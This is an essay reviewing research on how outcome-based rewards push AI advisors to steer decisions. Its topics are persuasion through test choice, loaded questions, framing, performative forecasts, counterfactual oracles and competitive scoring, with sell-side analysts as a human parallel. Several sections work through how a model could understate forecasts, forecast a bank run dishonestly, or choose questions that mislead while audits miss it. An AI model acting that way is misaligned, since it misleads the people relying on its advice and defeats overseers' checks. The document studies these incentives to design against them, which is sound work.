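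The advisor's advantage also depends on the decision being yes or no. A failed trial doesn't reduce its reward, because the board refuses to launch whether its estimate is 0 or 0.3. If the reward were proportional to the board's estimate, as it might be if the board set a budget for the project, every trial would bring the same reward on average. Purchases, clicks and approvals are yes-or-no decisions, so rewards based on them give an advisor a reason to choose tests that make a yes more likely.

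### Can a trained model commit to a test?

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the advisor can't distort or conceal the result once it knows it. This is roughly true in some of their examples, such as drug trials, whose sponsors have to register the design before they enrol any patients. The advisor can even be free to withhold the result, so long as anything it discloses is verifiable and the board knows which trial it ran. The board then knows that a result exists and treats silence as a fail, which forces the advisor to disclose (this is called unravelling). An advisor that secretly runs five trials and reports the best one breaks the assumption. Even without commitment, no form of communication could get a rational board to launch more than 60% of the time.

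A deployed model with fixed weights seems to meet the assumption that an advisor will keep to its reporting policy unusually well. Given the same facts and instructions, it produces each possible report with a fixed probability. A human advisor who had promised to pass only three of every seven bad projects would be tempted to pass the other four, but the model can't revise its policy when a particular project turns out to be bad.

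But the board also has to know the policy, and it can't tell from fixed weights how often a model recommends bad projects. It would need a long track record, or to run the model on old projects whose quality it already knows. A developer can also change the policy without changing the weights, by giving the model new instructions or different documents.

It is also unclear why training would lead to the 3/7 policy. Reinforcement learning usually rewards individual reports while readers' habits stay much the same. If the board currently launches whatever the advisor recommends, the advisor earns more reward by recommending one more bad project, until it recommends everything. The board then stops listening, as it does with uncheckable messages. A developer might arrive at the 3/7 policy by accident if it used several versions of the advisor for a long time each and kept the one with the most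 launches. The board would have time to learn how far to trust each version, so the most lenient versions would not get the most launches.

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) drops the commitment assumption. The AI in its model can lie and may be working against the person it advises, but its report must agree with data the person already has. Suppose a doctor knows that a treatment would help 40% of patients, and an attribute nobody has studied divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. The treatment would help everyone in the smaller group and nobody in the larger group. A hostile AI could report that the treatment would help two-thirds of the larger group and nobody in the smaller group. That agrees with the overall figure of 40%, so the doctor believes the report and treats only the larger group, where the treatment helps nobody.

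A board that only counts its advisor's recommendations has the same problem. Sixty recommendations per 100 projects could include all 30 good projects or none of them. Fudenberg and Liang relate their model to Lin and Liu's work on "credible persuasion", in which a policy is credible if the advisor wouldn't gain by secretly switching to another policy that sends each message just as often. The 3/7 policy is credible in this sense because the launch advisor earns the same from a bad project as from a good one, so it gains nothing by swapping them. It also loses nothing by swapping them, so its reward gives it no reason to keep the good projects among its recommendations.

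### Steering through questions

Asking a customer what they want is a kind of investigation. If a shopping assistant asks only about features where one product does well, the customer can answer truthfully and still end up with the wrong product.

Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested this on simulated shoppers with invented preferences. In each case, a language model asked the shopper one question about two products, and the shopper answered honestly. A separate recommender then chose a product without knowing which one was sponsored.

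In one example, the first pair of headphones is much better on one feature, the second is much more comfortable, and both have the same battery life. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares mainly about comfort will answer "comfort", but so will a shopper who cares mainly about the first pair's better feature, as long as comfort matters slightly more to them than battery life. Given the same answer, the recommender chooses the comfortable pair for both. On the test's scale of 0 to 1, that pair is worth 0.80 to the shopper who wants comfort but 0.53 to the other shopper, for whom the first pair is worth 0.76.

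Li compared three instructions to an assistant across 40 cases. When Li told the assistant to ask a neutral question, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time. The figure was also 40% when Li told the assistant that the platform would benefit from a sale but that the assistant should remain helpful. It rose to 70% when Li explicitly told the assistant to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's. Compared with neutral questions, these left 12 simulated shoppers worse off and none better off.

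The test therefore gives no evidence that a mild commercial incentive makes a model ask loaded questions, and it does not measure how real shoppers would respond. It does show that a loaded question can influence the recommendation even when the recommender is impartial. An AI judge that reviewed 20 of these conversations found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer, although five shoppers had received a clearly worse product. An audit for omission that checks only the final recommendation could miss the problem in the same way.

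### The same facts in different words

A rational reader would make the same decision after reading "92% handled" or "8% lost", but many real readers would not. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, measure the harm from framing as the average payoff a rational reader would get from the information in the text minus the average payoff a human reader gets from the text as written. They call a positive difference "rhetorical misalignment".

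In the experiment, 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience each answered about six multiple-choice questions from a set of 363 taken from the US Medical Licensing Examination. They first gave an answer and said how confident they were, then read an analysis by one of eight language models and could change their answer. After seeing the correct answer, they explained any change.

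The analyses raised participants' accuracy from 45.7% to 57.5% across 939 trials. But averaged over the models, participants switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 2.81% of trials. The rate ranged from zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 6.6% for a small version of Llama. In one case, about a patient who had earwax but reported hearing well, a participant abandoned the correct answer because the analysis raised the possibility of undiagnosed hearing loss.

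These switches can't all be due to framing, because the model's own answer was wrong in 35% of trials. Among participants who started with the correct answer, 10.3% switched to an incorrect one after reading an analysis with a wrong answer, and 5.6% did so after reading one with the right answer. The second figure is closer to a measure of framing, but the participants didn't see the same facts in neutral words, so some of them might have switched whatever the wording.

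Cheng and colleagues ran another test in which every model had to present the same set of facts. In place of human readers, they used a language model told either to reason by probability theory or to show common human biases. For the small Llama 3.1 model's texts, the "rational" reader answered 80.1% of questions correctly and the "biased" reader 74.0%. For GPT-5.1's texts, the figures were 92.3% and 91.9%. Stronger models' wording therefore seems to do less harm, at least when nobody has trained them to persuade. But both readers saw the same text, and a reader told to be biased might do worse with any wording, so the gap alone can't show how much of the harm came from the wording.

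An advisor can also combine framing with the choice of tests. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds framing to Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. Before it knows the facts, the advisor chooses a frame, such as a slogan that a clothing brand uses for a whole range of products. The frame sets the reader's starting belief, which may be wrong, and the reader then updates that belief rationally as evidence arrives.

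In the launch example, suppose every report opens with an enthusiastic paragraph about the company's record of innovation, which raises the board's starting estimate from 0.3, the true share of good projects, to 0.4. The board will then launch after a pass even if 2/3 of bad projects pass, because 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3) is 0.5. The advisor can therefore choose an easier trial and get the board to launch 76.7 projects per 100, of which 46.7 are bad. The company loses 16.7 per 100 projects, when it would have lost nothing by ignoring the advisor. The choice of trial alone can deprive a rational board of the benefit of advice, but it can't make the board worse off than having no advisor.

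Dütting and colleagues also show that framing is harder to optimise on its own than together with the evidence. Suppose the advisor cannot change the trial, and 3/7 of bad projects pass it. If the board's starting estimate is 0.3, it launches 60% of projects. If the wording lowers that estimate even slightly, a pass no longer brings it up to 0.5, and the board launches nothing. An advisor that can also adjust the trial avoids this drop by making the trial slightly stricter. At a starting estimate of 0.29, it could still get the board to launch 58.6% of projects.

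The researchers tried the combined method on an advertising problem, using language models both to write the slogans and to estimate what customers would believe after reading them. These estimates may not match how real customers would respond. In the researchers' model, the effect of a frame also depends on how much uncertainty the evidence leaves. With a perfect trial, the enthusiastic opening paragraph would change nothing, because the board would know which projects were bad.

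## Forecasts that change the decision they inform

An advisor rewarded for launches has a reason to favour them. A developer could try to remove that reason by rewarding the advisor only for accurate forecasts, whatever the board decides. This works when the forecast can't affect the event, as with the next day's temperature in Dallas. It can fail when the board acts on the forecast, because the board's decision then determines which forecasts anyone can check and how hard they were to get right.

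### Why a score for accuracy rewards honesty

The squared-error reward that Han and colleagues used is the negative of a loss called the Brier score. An advisor that believes an event has probability q and reports p has an average loss of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The report affects only (p − q)², which is zero when p equals q, so the advisor does best by stating the probability it believes. A formula with this property is a proper scoring rule, and it is strictly proper if every other report does worse. The other term, q(1 − q), is the loss that even an honest forecaster can't avoid. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and close to zero for an event that is almost certain either to happen or not to happen.

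Many formulas are strictly proper. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same language model with five such formulas on 7,076 questions about past news events. On 965 other questions, the average Brier loss fell from 0.186 before training to between 0.165 and 0.173 afterward, depending on the formula. The five models differed in how closely their stated probabilities matched actual frequencies, even though all five formulas reward the same honest report.

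The training algorithm can also undermine a proper scoring rule. A common one, GRPO, has the model forecast each question several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each forecast's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *AlphaBet* that the subtraction preserves the incentive for honesty but the division can distort it, because the spread of the rewards depends on how the event turned out. Suppose the true probability is 0.6 and the forecasts cluster closely around it. Their Brier scores then differ by about a third less when the event happens than when it doesn't, so the division gives extra weight to cases where it happens. Training pushes the forecasts towards 0.69, and this target rises as they do. Both teams left the division out.

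### When the forecast picks the option

Suppose the board must choose between two booking systems. System A would succeed with probability 0.6 and system B with probability 0.05. The advisor knows this and gives a forecast for each. The board installs whichever has the higher forecast, and the developer scores only that system's forecast, since nobody learns how the other one would have done.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Board installs | Chance of success | Advisor's average loss |
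|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.05 | A | 60% | 0.24 |
| 0.04 | 0.05 | B | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 0.60 | 0.61 | B | 5% | 0.361 |

By understating A, the advisor gets the board to install a system that will almost certainly fail, and cuts its own loss by four-fifths. Its forecast for B is exactly right and nobody tests its forecast for A, so an auditor would conclude from its record that it is an excellent forecaster. If it overstated B instead, the board would make the same decision, but the developer would score the false forecast.

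The advisor can expect a higher score when the board picks a more predictable option, even if that option is predictable because it is almost certain to fail. If the best option has a 60% chance of success, the advisor gains by steering the board to any option with a chance below 40%. If the best option has a 90% chance, the advisor gains only by steering the board to an option below 10%. When every option is unlikely to succeed, as with a list of speculative research projects, every worse option is more predictable than the best one.

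A board that is deciding whether to launch a single project has a similar problem, because the forecast can't be scored if the project doesn't launch. With the plain Brier loss, an unscored forecast adds no loss, so the advisor gains by talking the board out of any project whose success is uncertain. If the developer instead sets the reward at 1 minus the loss for each scored forecast and zero for the rest, the advisor gains from launches. It can give a project it knows to be bad a 0.5 chance of success, which is just enough for the board in the launch example to approve it, and still get a reward of 0.75. Adding the 1 doesn't change the incentives of a forecaster who can't affect the decision.

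Besides favoring predictable outcomes, an advisor may favor options whose current forecasts it can correct. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who will hire one of two software developers and rewards experts for improving on the current forecast. The current forecast is that A has a 60% chance of finishing on time and B has an 80% chance. An expert who believes the figures are 70% and 80% earns nothing by reporting them honestly, because the manager hires B, whose forecast needed no correction. If the expert instead reports 70% for A and less than 70% for B, the manager hires A and the expert is rewarded for correcting A's forecast. An AI developer that scored a new advisor by its improvement over an older one would create the same incentive.

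### Why the board has to take risks

In *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), Othman and Sandholm considered a board that always takes the option with the best forecast. They proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can make a single advisor reliably lead such a board to its best option.

Chen and colleagues proved a related result for several experts who forecast in turn. If the board is certain not to choose some option, no scoring rule can make honesty the single best policy for every expert. Suppose the board will never choose B, and two experts agree about everything except B. Any given report earns both of them the same score on average, so the same reports are best for both. But their honest reports differ, so honesty can't be the single best policy for both.

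The remedy is to give every option some chance and divide the score by that chance. Let d be the probability that the board chooses an option, and L the average loss on the advisor's forecast for it. With two options, the advisor's expected loss is

d_A × (L_A / d_A) + d_B × (L_B / d_B)
= L_A + L_B.

The probabilities cancel, so the advisor can't gain by changing them, and its expected loss is the sum of the losses it would expect if the board tested both options. Suppose the board installs the better-looking system 90% of the time and the other 10%. The honest advisor's expected loss is 0.24 + 0.0475, or 0.2875. If it reports 0.04 for A, its expected loss rises to 0.601. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen et al., 2014) compares this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each test. Students will prepare evenly if the assistant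 might mark any question and gives more weight to those least likely to be marked.

To keep the advisor honest this way, the board must sometimes install the worse system, which lowers its chance of success from 60% to 54.5%. If it installs B only 1% of the time, it avoids nearly all of that drop, but the developer then has to multiply B's score by 100. When the board does install B and B succeeds, the advisor loses about 90 points, compared with a typical loss of well under 1. Training on such rare and extreme scores takes a lot of data, and a company paying human experts this way could face an unlimited bill.

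The board also has to keep its promise to choose at random. Chen and colleagues concede that a manager who knows which developer is faster can't credibly promise to risk hiring the slower one. Even a small chance of choosing some options, such as withholding a treatment that probably works, may be unacceptable.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of a proxy that can be observed whichever option the board chooses, so the board doesn't have to randomise its decision. This helps only to the extent that the proxy tracks success. The developer could also ask the advisor for a single recommendation and tie its reward to the board's results, if the developer can measure what the board values.

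### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

In the example, each system's chance of success was fixed, and the forecast affected only which system the board installed. A forecast can also change the chance of the event it describes, as when a prediction that a company will go bankrupt causes the bankruptcy. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction*.

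In a version of the coin-tossing example, suppose staff work harder on a system they expect to succeed, so that a public forecast of p gives it a 0.6 + 0.2p chance of success. A forecast of 0.75 is honest, because it makes the chance exactly 0.75, and its average Brier loss is 0.1875. A forecast of 0.833 raises the chance only to 0.767, so it is nearly 7 percentage points too high. But its average loss is slightly lower, at 0.183, because the higher forecast makes the outcome more predictable.

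With the Brier score, the most rewarding forecast differs from the true probability by the strength of the forecast's influence times its distance from 0.5, unless it reaches 0 or 1 first. In this case the difference is 0.2 × 0.333, or about 0.067. With an influence of this strength, the most rewarding forecast is never off by more than 10 percentage points. If the forecast has no influence, the most rewarding forecast is the true probability.

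*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that such errors are normal. Under mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, a forecast between 0 and 1 that maximises a smooth, strictly proper score is almost never honest. For events with two outcomes, the paper constructs scoring rules that make the error as small as the developer likes. Under these rules, however, the penalty for a given error varies so much with the probability being forecast that a model could learn to forecast well near 2/3 and badly near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

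Their example of a bank run shows that honesty may not be enough either. A newspaper's AI forecasts the probability p that depositors will rush to withdraw their money, and readers react, which makes the actual probability

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run are all accurate, because each one produces the probability it states. The bank would much prefer 10%, but forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same average Brier loss, 0.09. The AI can reduce its average loss to 0.054, the lowest possible, by dishonestly forecasting that a run is certain, since the formula puts the actual probability after that forecast at 94.6%.

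### What retraining does instead

An AI that maximised its score would forecast a bank run with certainty, but ordinary retraining wouldn't necessarily produce such an AI. Suppose the developer publishes a forecast, records how often the event happens, and trains the next version to match those records. The records are fixed before training starts, so the new version can reduce its loss only by matching them more closely. In the staff example, a first forecast of 0.5 leads to a success rate of 0.7, the next forecast of 0.7 leads to a rate of 0.74, and the forecasts settle at the honest figure of 0.75.

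Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles in this way if the predictions' influence is weak enough and the loss function is suitably curved, and that it may never settle otherwise. Oesterheld and colleagues see a safety advantage, because the model ends up honest without having chosen the outcome to improve its score. But the outcome then depends on the first forecast. In the bank example, one just below 60% leads to a stable forecast of 10%, and one just above it leads to 90%.

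Sometimes no forecast would be accurate once acted on, so retraining can't find an honest one. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. Any forecast above 70% is far too high because it triggers the extra care, and any other forecast is too low because the patient doesn't get that care. Retraining therefore keeps moving the forecast back and forth across the threshold. The forecast with the best average score is exactly 70%, which withholds the extra care.

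The unit could ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without. The advisor can then answer both honestly, but the problem of the two booking systems also arises. The advisor does best by reporting a 90% risk of death without the care and a higher risk with it. The unit then withholds the care, which benefits the advisor because a death is easier to predict than a recovery.

### Rewarding only the forecasts that nobody reads

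In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose a "counterfactual oracle", which earns reward only when nobody reads its forecast. On a small, random share of occasions, the system hides the forecast from everyone, and a program automatically scores it after the event. On all other occasions, people read the forecast and the oracle earns no reward. By Everitt and colleagues' test, no path leads from the forecast through people's decisions to the reward, as a diagram in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows.

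The advisor then forecasts what would happen if nobody read the forecast, which may not be what people need to know. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read the forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on the ones people read. For a company that would otherwise have earned 6 units, it learned to forecast 6. When people read that forecast, the company earned 7.8, whereas a forecast of 10.5 would have come true.

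The design also needs a way to check answers on the hidden occasions, when the board has to install a booking system without advice. If it always installs A on those occasions, the advisor never has a reason to be honest about B. Choosing between them by coin toss would solve this. The design therefore still needs some random choices, but only on the hidden occasions, and the board could follow the advice on every other occasion. The board also can't ask a second advisor when the first one's forecast is hidden, because the first would then be forecasting what happens when people act on the second's answer.

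### Setting advisors against each other

Hudson's remedy is to ask at least two advisors and reward each with its score minus the average score of the others. Suppose two advisors both know the true chances for A and B, and the board goes by the more favourable forecast for each system. If both are honest, each earns zero on average whichever system the board installs, because a system that is easy to predict raises both scores equally. If one gives A a chance of 0.04, the board still sees the other's forecast of 0.6 and installs A, and the dishonest advisor loses 0.31 on average. If both give A a chance of 0.04, the board installs B and both earn zero on average, but either could gain an average of 0.31 by telling the truth about A.

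Hudson proves in general that in every equilibrium the board takes its best option without randomising, and the advisors are honest about that option. Their forecasts for the other options may be somewhat wrong. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only competitive scores of this kind can achieve this.

The proof assumes that every advisor knows the true probabilities. Without that assumption, an advisor can gain by lying. In the hiring example, suppose one advisor knows that A has a 70% chance of finishing on time, while its rival believes 50%. Both know that B has an 80% chance. If the informed advisor is honest, the manager hires B and the advisor earns nothing. If it says 81% for A, the manager hires A, the worse developer. The informed advisor's forecast is then 11 points too high, but its rival's is 20 points too low, so it earns 0.04 − 0.012, or about 0.028.

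The options also have to be specific. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for forecasts about restaurants but not dishes, which leaves the advisor free to influence what the diner orders.

Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, using a training method that deliberately let the models gain from influencing the decision. Models trained with an ordinary accuracy score got better at predicting the outcome of the chosen action but worse at predicting outcomes across all actions, and the benefit to the simulated user soon stopped growing. With competitive scores, both accuracy and the user's benefit kept rising. This held when the two forecasts came from slightly different versions of one model, so small differences between advisors may be harmless. Competitive training also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned to manipulate.

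### Does current training create this incentive?

Most current training of forecasters uses past events, so nothing the model writes during training can change what happened. Turtel and colleagues gave their model only articles from before a cutoff date, and a separate system without access to the forecast worked out the answer from later articles. Ye and colleagues trained on 1,028 events from the betting site Polymarket, all of which had ended. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes other systems that learn from past events in this way.

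Han and colleagues' agents come closer to being rewarded for outcomes they influence, because they forecast events that haven't happened yet. The forecasts can't affect those events while nobody acts on them. But if the developers published forecasts of share prices and traders believed them, the forecasts could change the prices.

Even then, whether steering is rewarded would depend on the training method. Turtel and colleagues compare several forecasts for the same question and reward each for beating the group's average. If the board acted on one of those forecasts and the developer scored all of them on the system the board installed, an easy outcome would help every forecast equally, so steering would earn nothing. Their reward is Hudson's competitive score multiplied by a constant.

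The protection disappears if each forecast leads to its own decision, as when an advisor talks to many users and the developer scores each conversation by its own result. Suppose the model sometimes gives A a chance of 0.6 and sometimes 0.04. Conversations with the lower figure have an average loss of 0.0475 instead of 0.24, so reinforcement learning makes the lower figure more common. The algorithm doesn't have to represent how the forecast affects the decision, because the reward already includes that effect.

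Hudson lists other ways the behaviour could arise. A model trained only on past events might choose its forecasts by searching for the best expected score, and keep doing so after deployment, when its forecasts do affect events. No study described here has found a deployed forecaster doing this. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) points out that language-model systems which update themselves after deployment can change their own future training data, which would be a step towards training on outcomes their forecasts affect. Even without such updates, a developer that compared two deployed advisors by their Brier scores would keep the one that steers boards to system B and retire the honest one.

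## The case of sell-side stock analysts

Banks tied the pay of sell-side stock analysts to outcomes long before language models existed, and researchers have compared more than 100,000 of the analysts' recommendations with what happened next. A sell-side analyst works for a bank or brokerage and follows a group of companies, usually in one industry. The analyst forecasts their earnings and recommends whether investors should buy, hold or sell the companies' shares.

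The bank may also want those companies as clients. When a company first sells shares to the public, in an initial public offering (IPO), it pays a bank to underwrite the sale, which includes setting the price and finding buyers. An analyst's favourable report to investors might help the bank win that work, or the company's next share sale.

The bank's brokerage business creates another incentive, because it earns a commission whenever customers trade. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analyst Conflicts Matter?*, point out that anyone can act on advice to buy, while advice to sell is useful mainly to people who already own the shares. Others can bet against the shares, but doing so is costly. Optimism therefore tends to bring in more trades than pessimism.

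### How pay and promotion carried the incentive

Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, describe how banks in the 1990s based analysts' pay mainly on reputation and revenue. Banks judged reputation largely by an annual magazine poll of more than 750 money managers and institutions. The poll covered stock picking, earnings estimates, written reports and overall service, but only the first two depend directly on being right. Analysts who helped attract underwriting business could earn bonuses two to four times as large as those of analysts who didn't. An internal Morgan Stanley memo, which the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 1992, set out the aim that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

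Optimism also helped analysts' careers. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerages between 1983 and 2000. They had no data on individual pay, so they tracked moves into and out of each year's ten most prestigious firms, where pay was much higher. They scored each analyst's accuracy and optimism over three years. Accuracy was relative to others covering the same companies, and optimism was the share of the analyst's earnings forecasts that were above the average of other analysts' forecasts.

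An experienced analyst at a less prestigious firm had a 2.7% chance of moving to a top firm in a given year. Being among the most accurate tenth of analysts raised that chance by about 1.1 percentage points. Being among the most optimistic tenth raised it by about 2.5 points, nearly doubling it, even after Hong and Kubik controlled for accuracy. These estimates have wide margins of error, but they suggest that optimism helped analysts move up at least as much as accuracy did. Extreme pessimists did not do clearly worse than analysts in the middle, so employers seem to have rewarded optimism more than they penalized pessimism.

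Accuracy still affected analysts' careers. At the top firms, the least accurate tenth were about 62% more likely than other analysts to move to a less prestigious firm. But the penalty for inaccuracy was smaller for analysts who covered more of their own firm's underwriting clients, and it shrank during the stock market boom of the late 1990s. Being in the least accurate tenth raised the yearly risk of moving down by 8.1 percentage points before 1996 and by 4.6 points from 1996 to 2000.

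Hong and Kubik can't tell whether analysts raised their forecasts to get promoted or whether firms promoted people who were already optimistic. Their best-known example could be a case of selection. Merrill Lynch lost Jonathan Cohen, who relied on valuation models and would not accept technology companies' own projections, and hired Henry Blodget, who was happy to accept them. A firm that keeps making choices like this will fill its most influential jobs with optimists, even if it never asks anyone to change a forecast and all of them believe what they write. Reinforcement learning can favour optimism in the same way.

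### What happened to the shares they recommended

Michaely and Womack tested whether underwriters' analysts gave worse advice about their own clients. They studied 391 companies that went public in the United States in 1990 and 1991 and found 214 new "buy" recommendations in the first year after the offerings. Analysts at the lead underwriter, the bank in charge of the offering, made 112, and analysts at other firms made the other 102, the comparison group. The table gives average returns, minus the returns on shares of similar-sized companies.

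| Period | Lead underwriter's analysts | Other analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| One year after it | −5.3% | +13.1% |

Shares that an underwriter's analysts recommended were, a year later, 18.4 percentage points behind those that outsiders recommended, even though an underwriter learns a lot about a company while preparing its offering. The gap was still 15.5 points after Michaely and Womack adjusted for industry, company size and the time since the offering.

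The timing of the recommendations suggests that underwriters were supporting weak share prices. US rules barred them from commenting on a new company's value for 25 days after the offering. In the first two months, lead underwriters issued 75 buy recommendations, against 50 from all other firms combined. The underwriters tended to recommend shares that had been falling, while other firms tended to recommend shares that had been rising. Only three of the 360 recommendations on these companies were to sell, and none came from an underwriter.

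Differences in skill between banks don't explain the gap. For each of 14 large banks, Michaely and Womack compared the recommended shares that the bank had underwritten with those that another bank had underwritten. At 12 of the 14, the shares underwritten by another bank did better. The size of the gap is less certain. The sample covers only two years of offerings, and the significance tests treat each recommendation as independent, even though many of the companies went public within a few months of one another.

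### Could the analysts have been sincere?

A company might choose a bank whose analyst already likes it. Suppose its shares are worth $10, and analysts at three banks honestly estimate $8, $10 and $12. If the company hires the bank with the highest estimate as its underwriter, that bank's analyst will be $2 too optimistic. Economists call this the winner's curse. The analyst may then become attached to a company the bank has taken public and explain away bad news.

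Michaely and Womack accept that these explanations fit most of their results. They asked 26 investment professionals to choose between the winner's curse and a deliberate favour to clients as the explanation for the bias, and 23 chose the favour, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers. The bankers' answers carry some weight because they went against the bankers' own interest. But the sample was small, respondents were told at the start that a bias existed, and most of them had no way of knowing what other analysts believed.

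Agrawal and Chen avoid the problem by ignoring which bank underwrote which company. For 232 firms that employed analysts, they calculated the share of revenue that came from investment banking, which an individual analyst can hardly affect. They examined 110,493 recommendations that 4,089 analysts made between 1994 and 2003. Analysts at firms that relied more on investment banking were more optimistic. An increase of about 12 percentage points in banking's share of revenue raised the chance of an above-average recommendation from 25.8% to about 27.3%. Commissions had a much smaller effect.

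This suggests that the incentive itself has an effect, but a modest one across all recommendations. The measure can't separate reports on clients from reports on companies with no connection to the bank, so it would dilute any bias concentrated in reports on clients. Studies also disagree on the direction of the effect. Cowen, Groysberg and Healy (2006), cited by Agrawal and Chen, found that firms with both banking and brokerage businesses were less optimistic than brokerage-only firms.

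The most telling evidence about analysts' sincerity comes from comparing different things the same analyst published. *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) compares recommendations with forecasts of annual earnings. An analyst who sincerely overrates a company should be too positive in both. But an analyst who wants to please the company's managers has a reason to combine a "buy" recommendation with a low forecast shortly before results are announced, because managers like "buy" recommendations and want a forecast they can beat.

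Analysts whose bank had underwritten a company's shares gave it a recommendation above their peers' average 69% of the time, compared with 54% for other analysts. Their earnings forecasts were above average 39% of the time, compared with 35% for other analysts, but this difference was not significant. In a later version of the paper, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009) compared each analyst's recommendation and forecast for the same company. Among underwriters' analysts, those with the most favourable recommendations made the most pessimistic forecasts, whereas among other analysts, favourable recommendations were weakly associated with optimistic forecasts. Underwriters' analysts were also more likely to make a final forecast that the company then beat.

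Sincere optimism can't easily account for this. An analyst might expect a bad year from a company with good long-term prospects, but underwriters' analysts have no obvious reason to hold that combination of views so often. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found wide differences between individuals, and an analyst who distorted recommendations in one period tended to do so in later ones. They don't conclude that every such analyst was insincere.

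Conflicts of interest also seem to matter more when a claim takes longer to check. In a companion study, Agrawal and Chen found that conflicts were associated with higher projections of long-term growth but not with higher short-term earnings forecasts, which can be checked against the next quarter's results. An outcome-linked reward might similarly affect a model's statements about a project's distant prospects more than its forecasts of figures the board will see next month.

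It is less clear that distortion benefited the banks. Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm, whose work Agrawal and Chen summarise, found that optimistic recommendations generally didn't help a bank win underwriting business, though they did help it win the junior role of co-manager in offerings led by a commercial bank. The analysts appear to have responded to a reward that they or their employers expected but seldom received. Rewarding a model for actual sales or contracts would do little to reinforce optimism that didn't produce them. But if the reward came from a supervisor who merely believed that optimism wins clients, the model could learn the same habit as the analysts.

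### Dropping a company instead of criticising it

An analyst who thinks poorly of a company can stop writing about it instead of calling it a good investment. McNichols and O'Brien studied this in 1997 with data on 523 analysts, 129 brokerages and 3,774 companies. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Trouble with Good News* (1997), they found that analysts tended to start covering companies when their information was favourable and to stop when it was unfavourable, so the bad news seldom appeared in their last report.

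The companies' results fit this pattern. Newly added companies had a higher return on equity, which is profit relative to the shareholders' investment, than companies that analysts already covered. Companies they dropped had a lower return, and companies that none of them covered had the lowest. When analysts did deliver bad news, they were slower to do so, with a median gap of 127 days for downgrades and 98 for upgrades.

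Suppose an analyst honestly rates 100 companies from 1 (strong sell) to 5 (strong buy), with 20 companies at each level, and then stops covering the 40 rated 1 or 2. The average published rating rises from 3 to 4, even though every remaining rating is honest. In Agrawal and Chen's data, fewer than 6% of recommendations were to sell. Selective reporting of this kind can explain some of the shortage of sell recommendations, but the data can't show how much of it came from dropped companies and how much from inflated ratings.

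Analysts sometimes stop covering a company for innocent reasons, much as an advisor in Dye's model may be silent because it has no evidence, so treating the end of coverage as bad news can mislead a sceptical investor. Agrawal and Chen found many cases in which an analyst stopped covering a company and issued a new recommendation a month or two later. Staff at the data provider told them that these pauses probably reflected legal quiet periods or reassignments within the firm. Agrawal and Chen therefore counted coverage as ended only if the analyst made no recommendation for the next six months, but an investor who has to decide today can't wait that long.

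A lack of recommendations from other advisors may be easier to interpret. In Michaely and Womack's sample, companies that only their own underwriter recommended were 18.1% behind similar-sized companies two years after the offering. Companies that only outsiders recommended were 45.0% ahead. An investor couldn't have traded on these exact groups, because the researchers formed them after a full year of recommendations. But the pattern suggests that when a bank recommended its client, the lack of outside recommendations was informative.

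This pattern can arise without a conflict of interest involving an underwriting client. McNichols and O'Brien didn't examine underwriters' analysts separately, and McNichols suggested more ordinary motives: analysts want a reputation for finding winners, a good story interests more customers than a bad one, and company managers provide information as well as fees. She also speculated that analysts might warn large fund managers by telephone but leave the warning out of their public reports. An AI system that chooses which projects to write up could produce the same pattern if favourable write-ups earned it more reward.

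### Which investors corrected for the bias

Agrawal and Chen used share prices to test whether investors discount conflicted advice. If they do, an upgrade from a firm that depends heavily on investment banking should raise the price less than an upgrade from another firm. A downgrade from such a firm should lower the price more, because an analyst who criticises a company against the employer's interest is easier to believe. They found both effects, even during the boom of the late 1990s. They also found that shares' performance in the year after a recommendation changed was unrelated to the size of the conflict, as expected if investors had already allowed for the bias.

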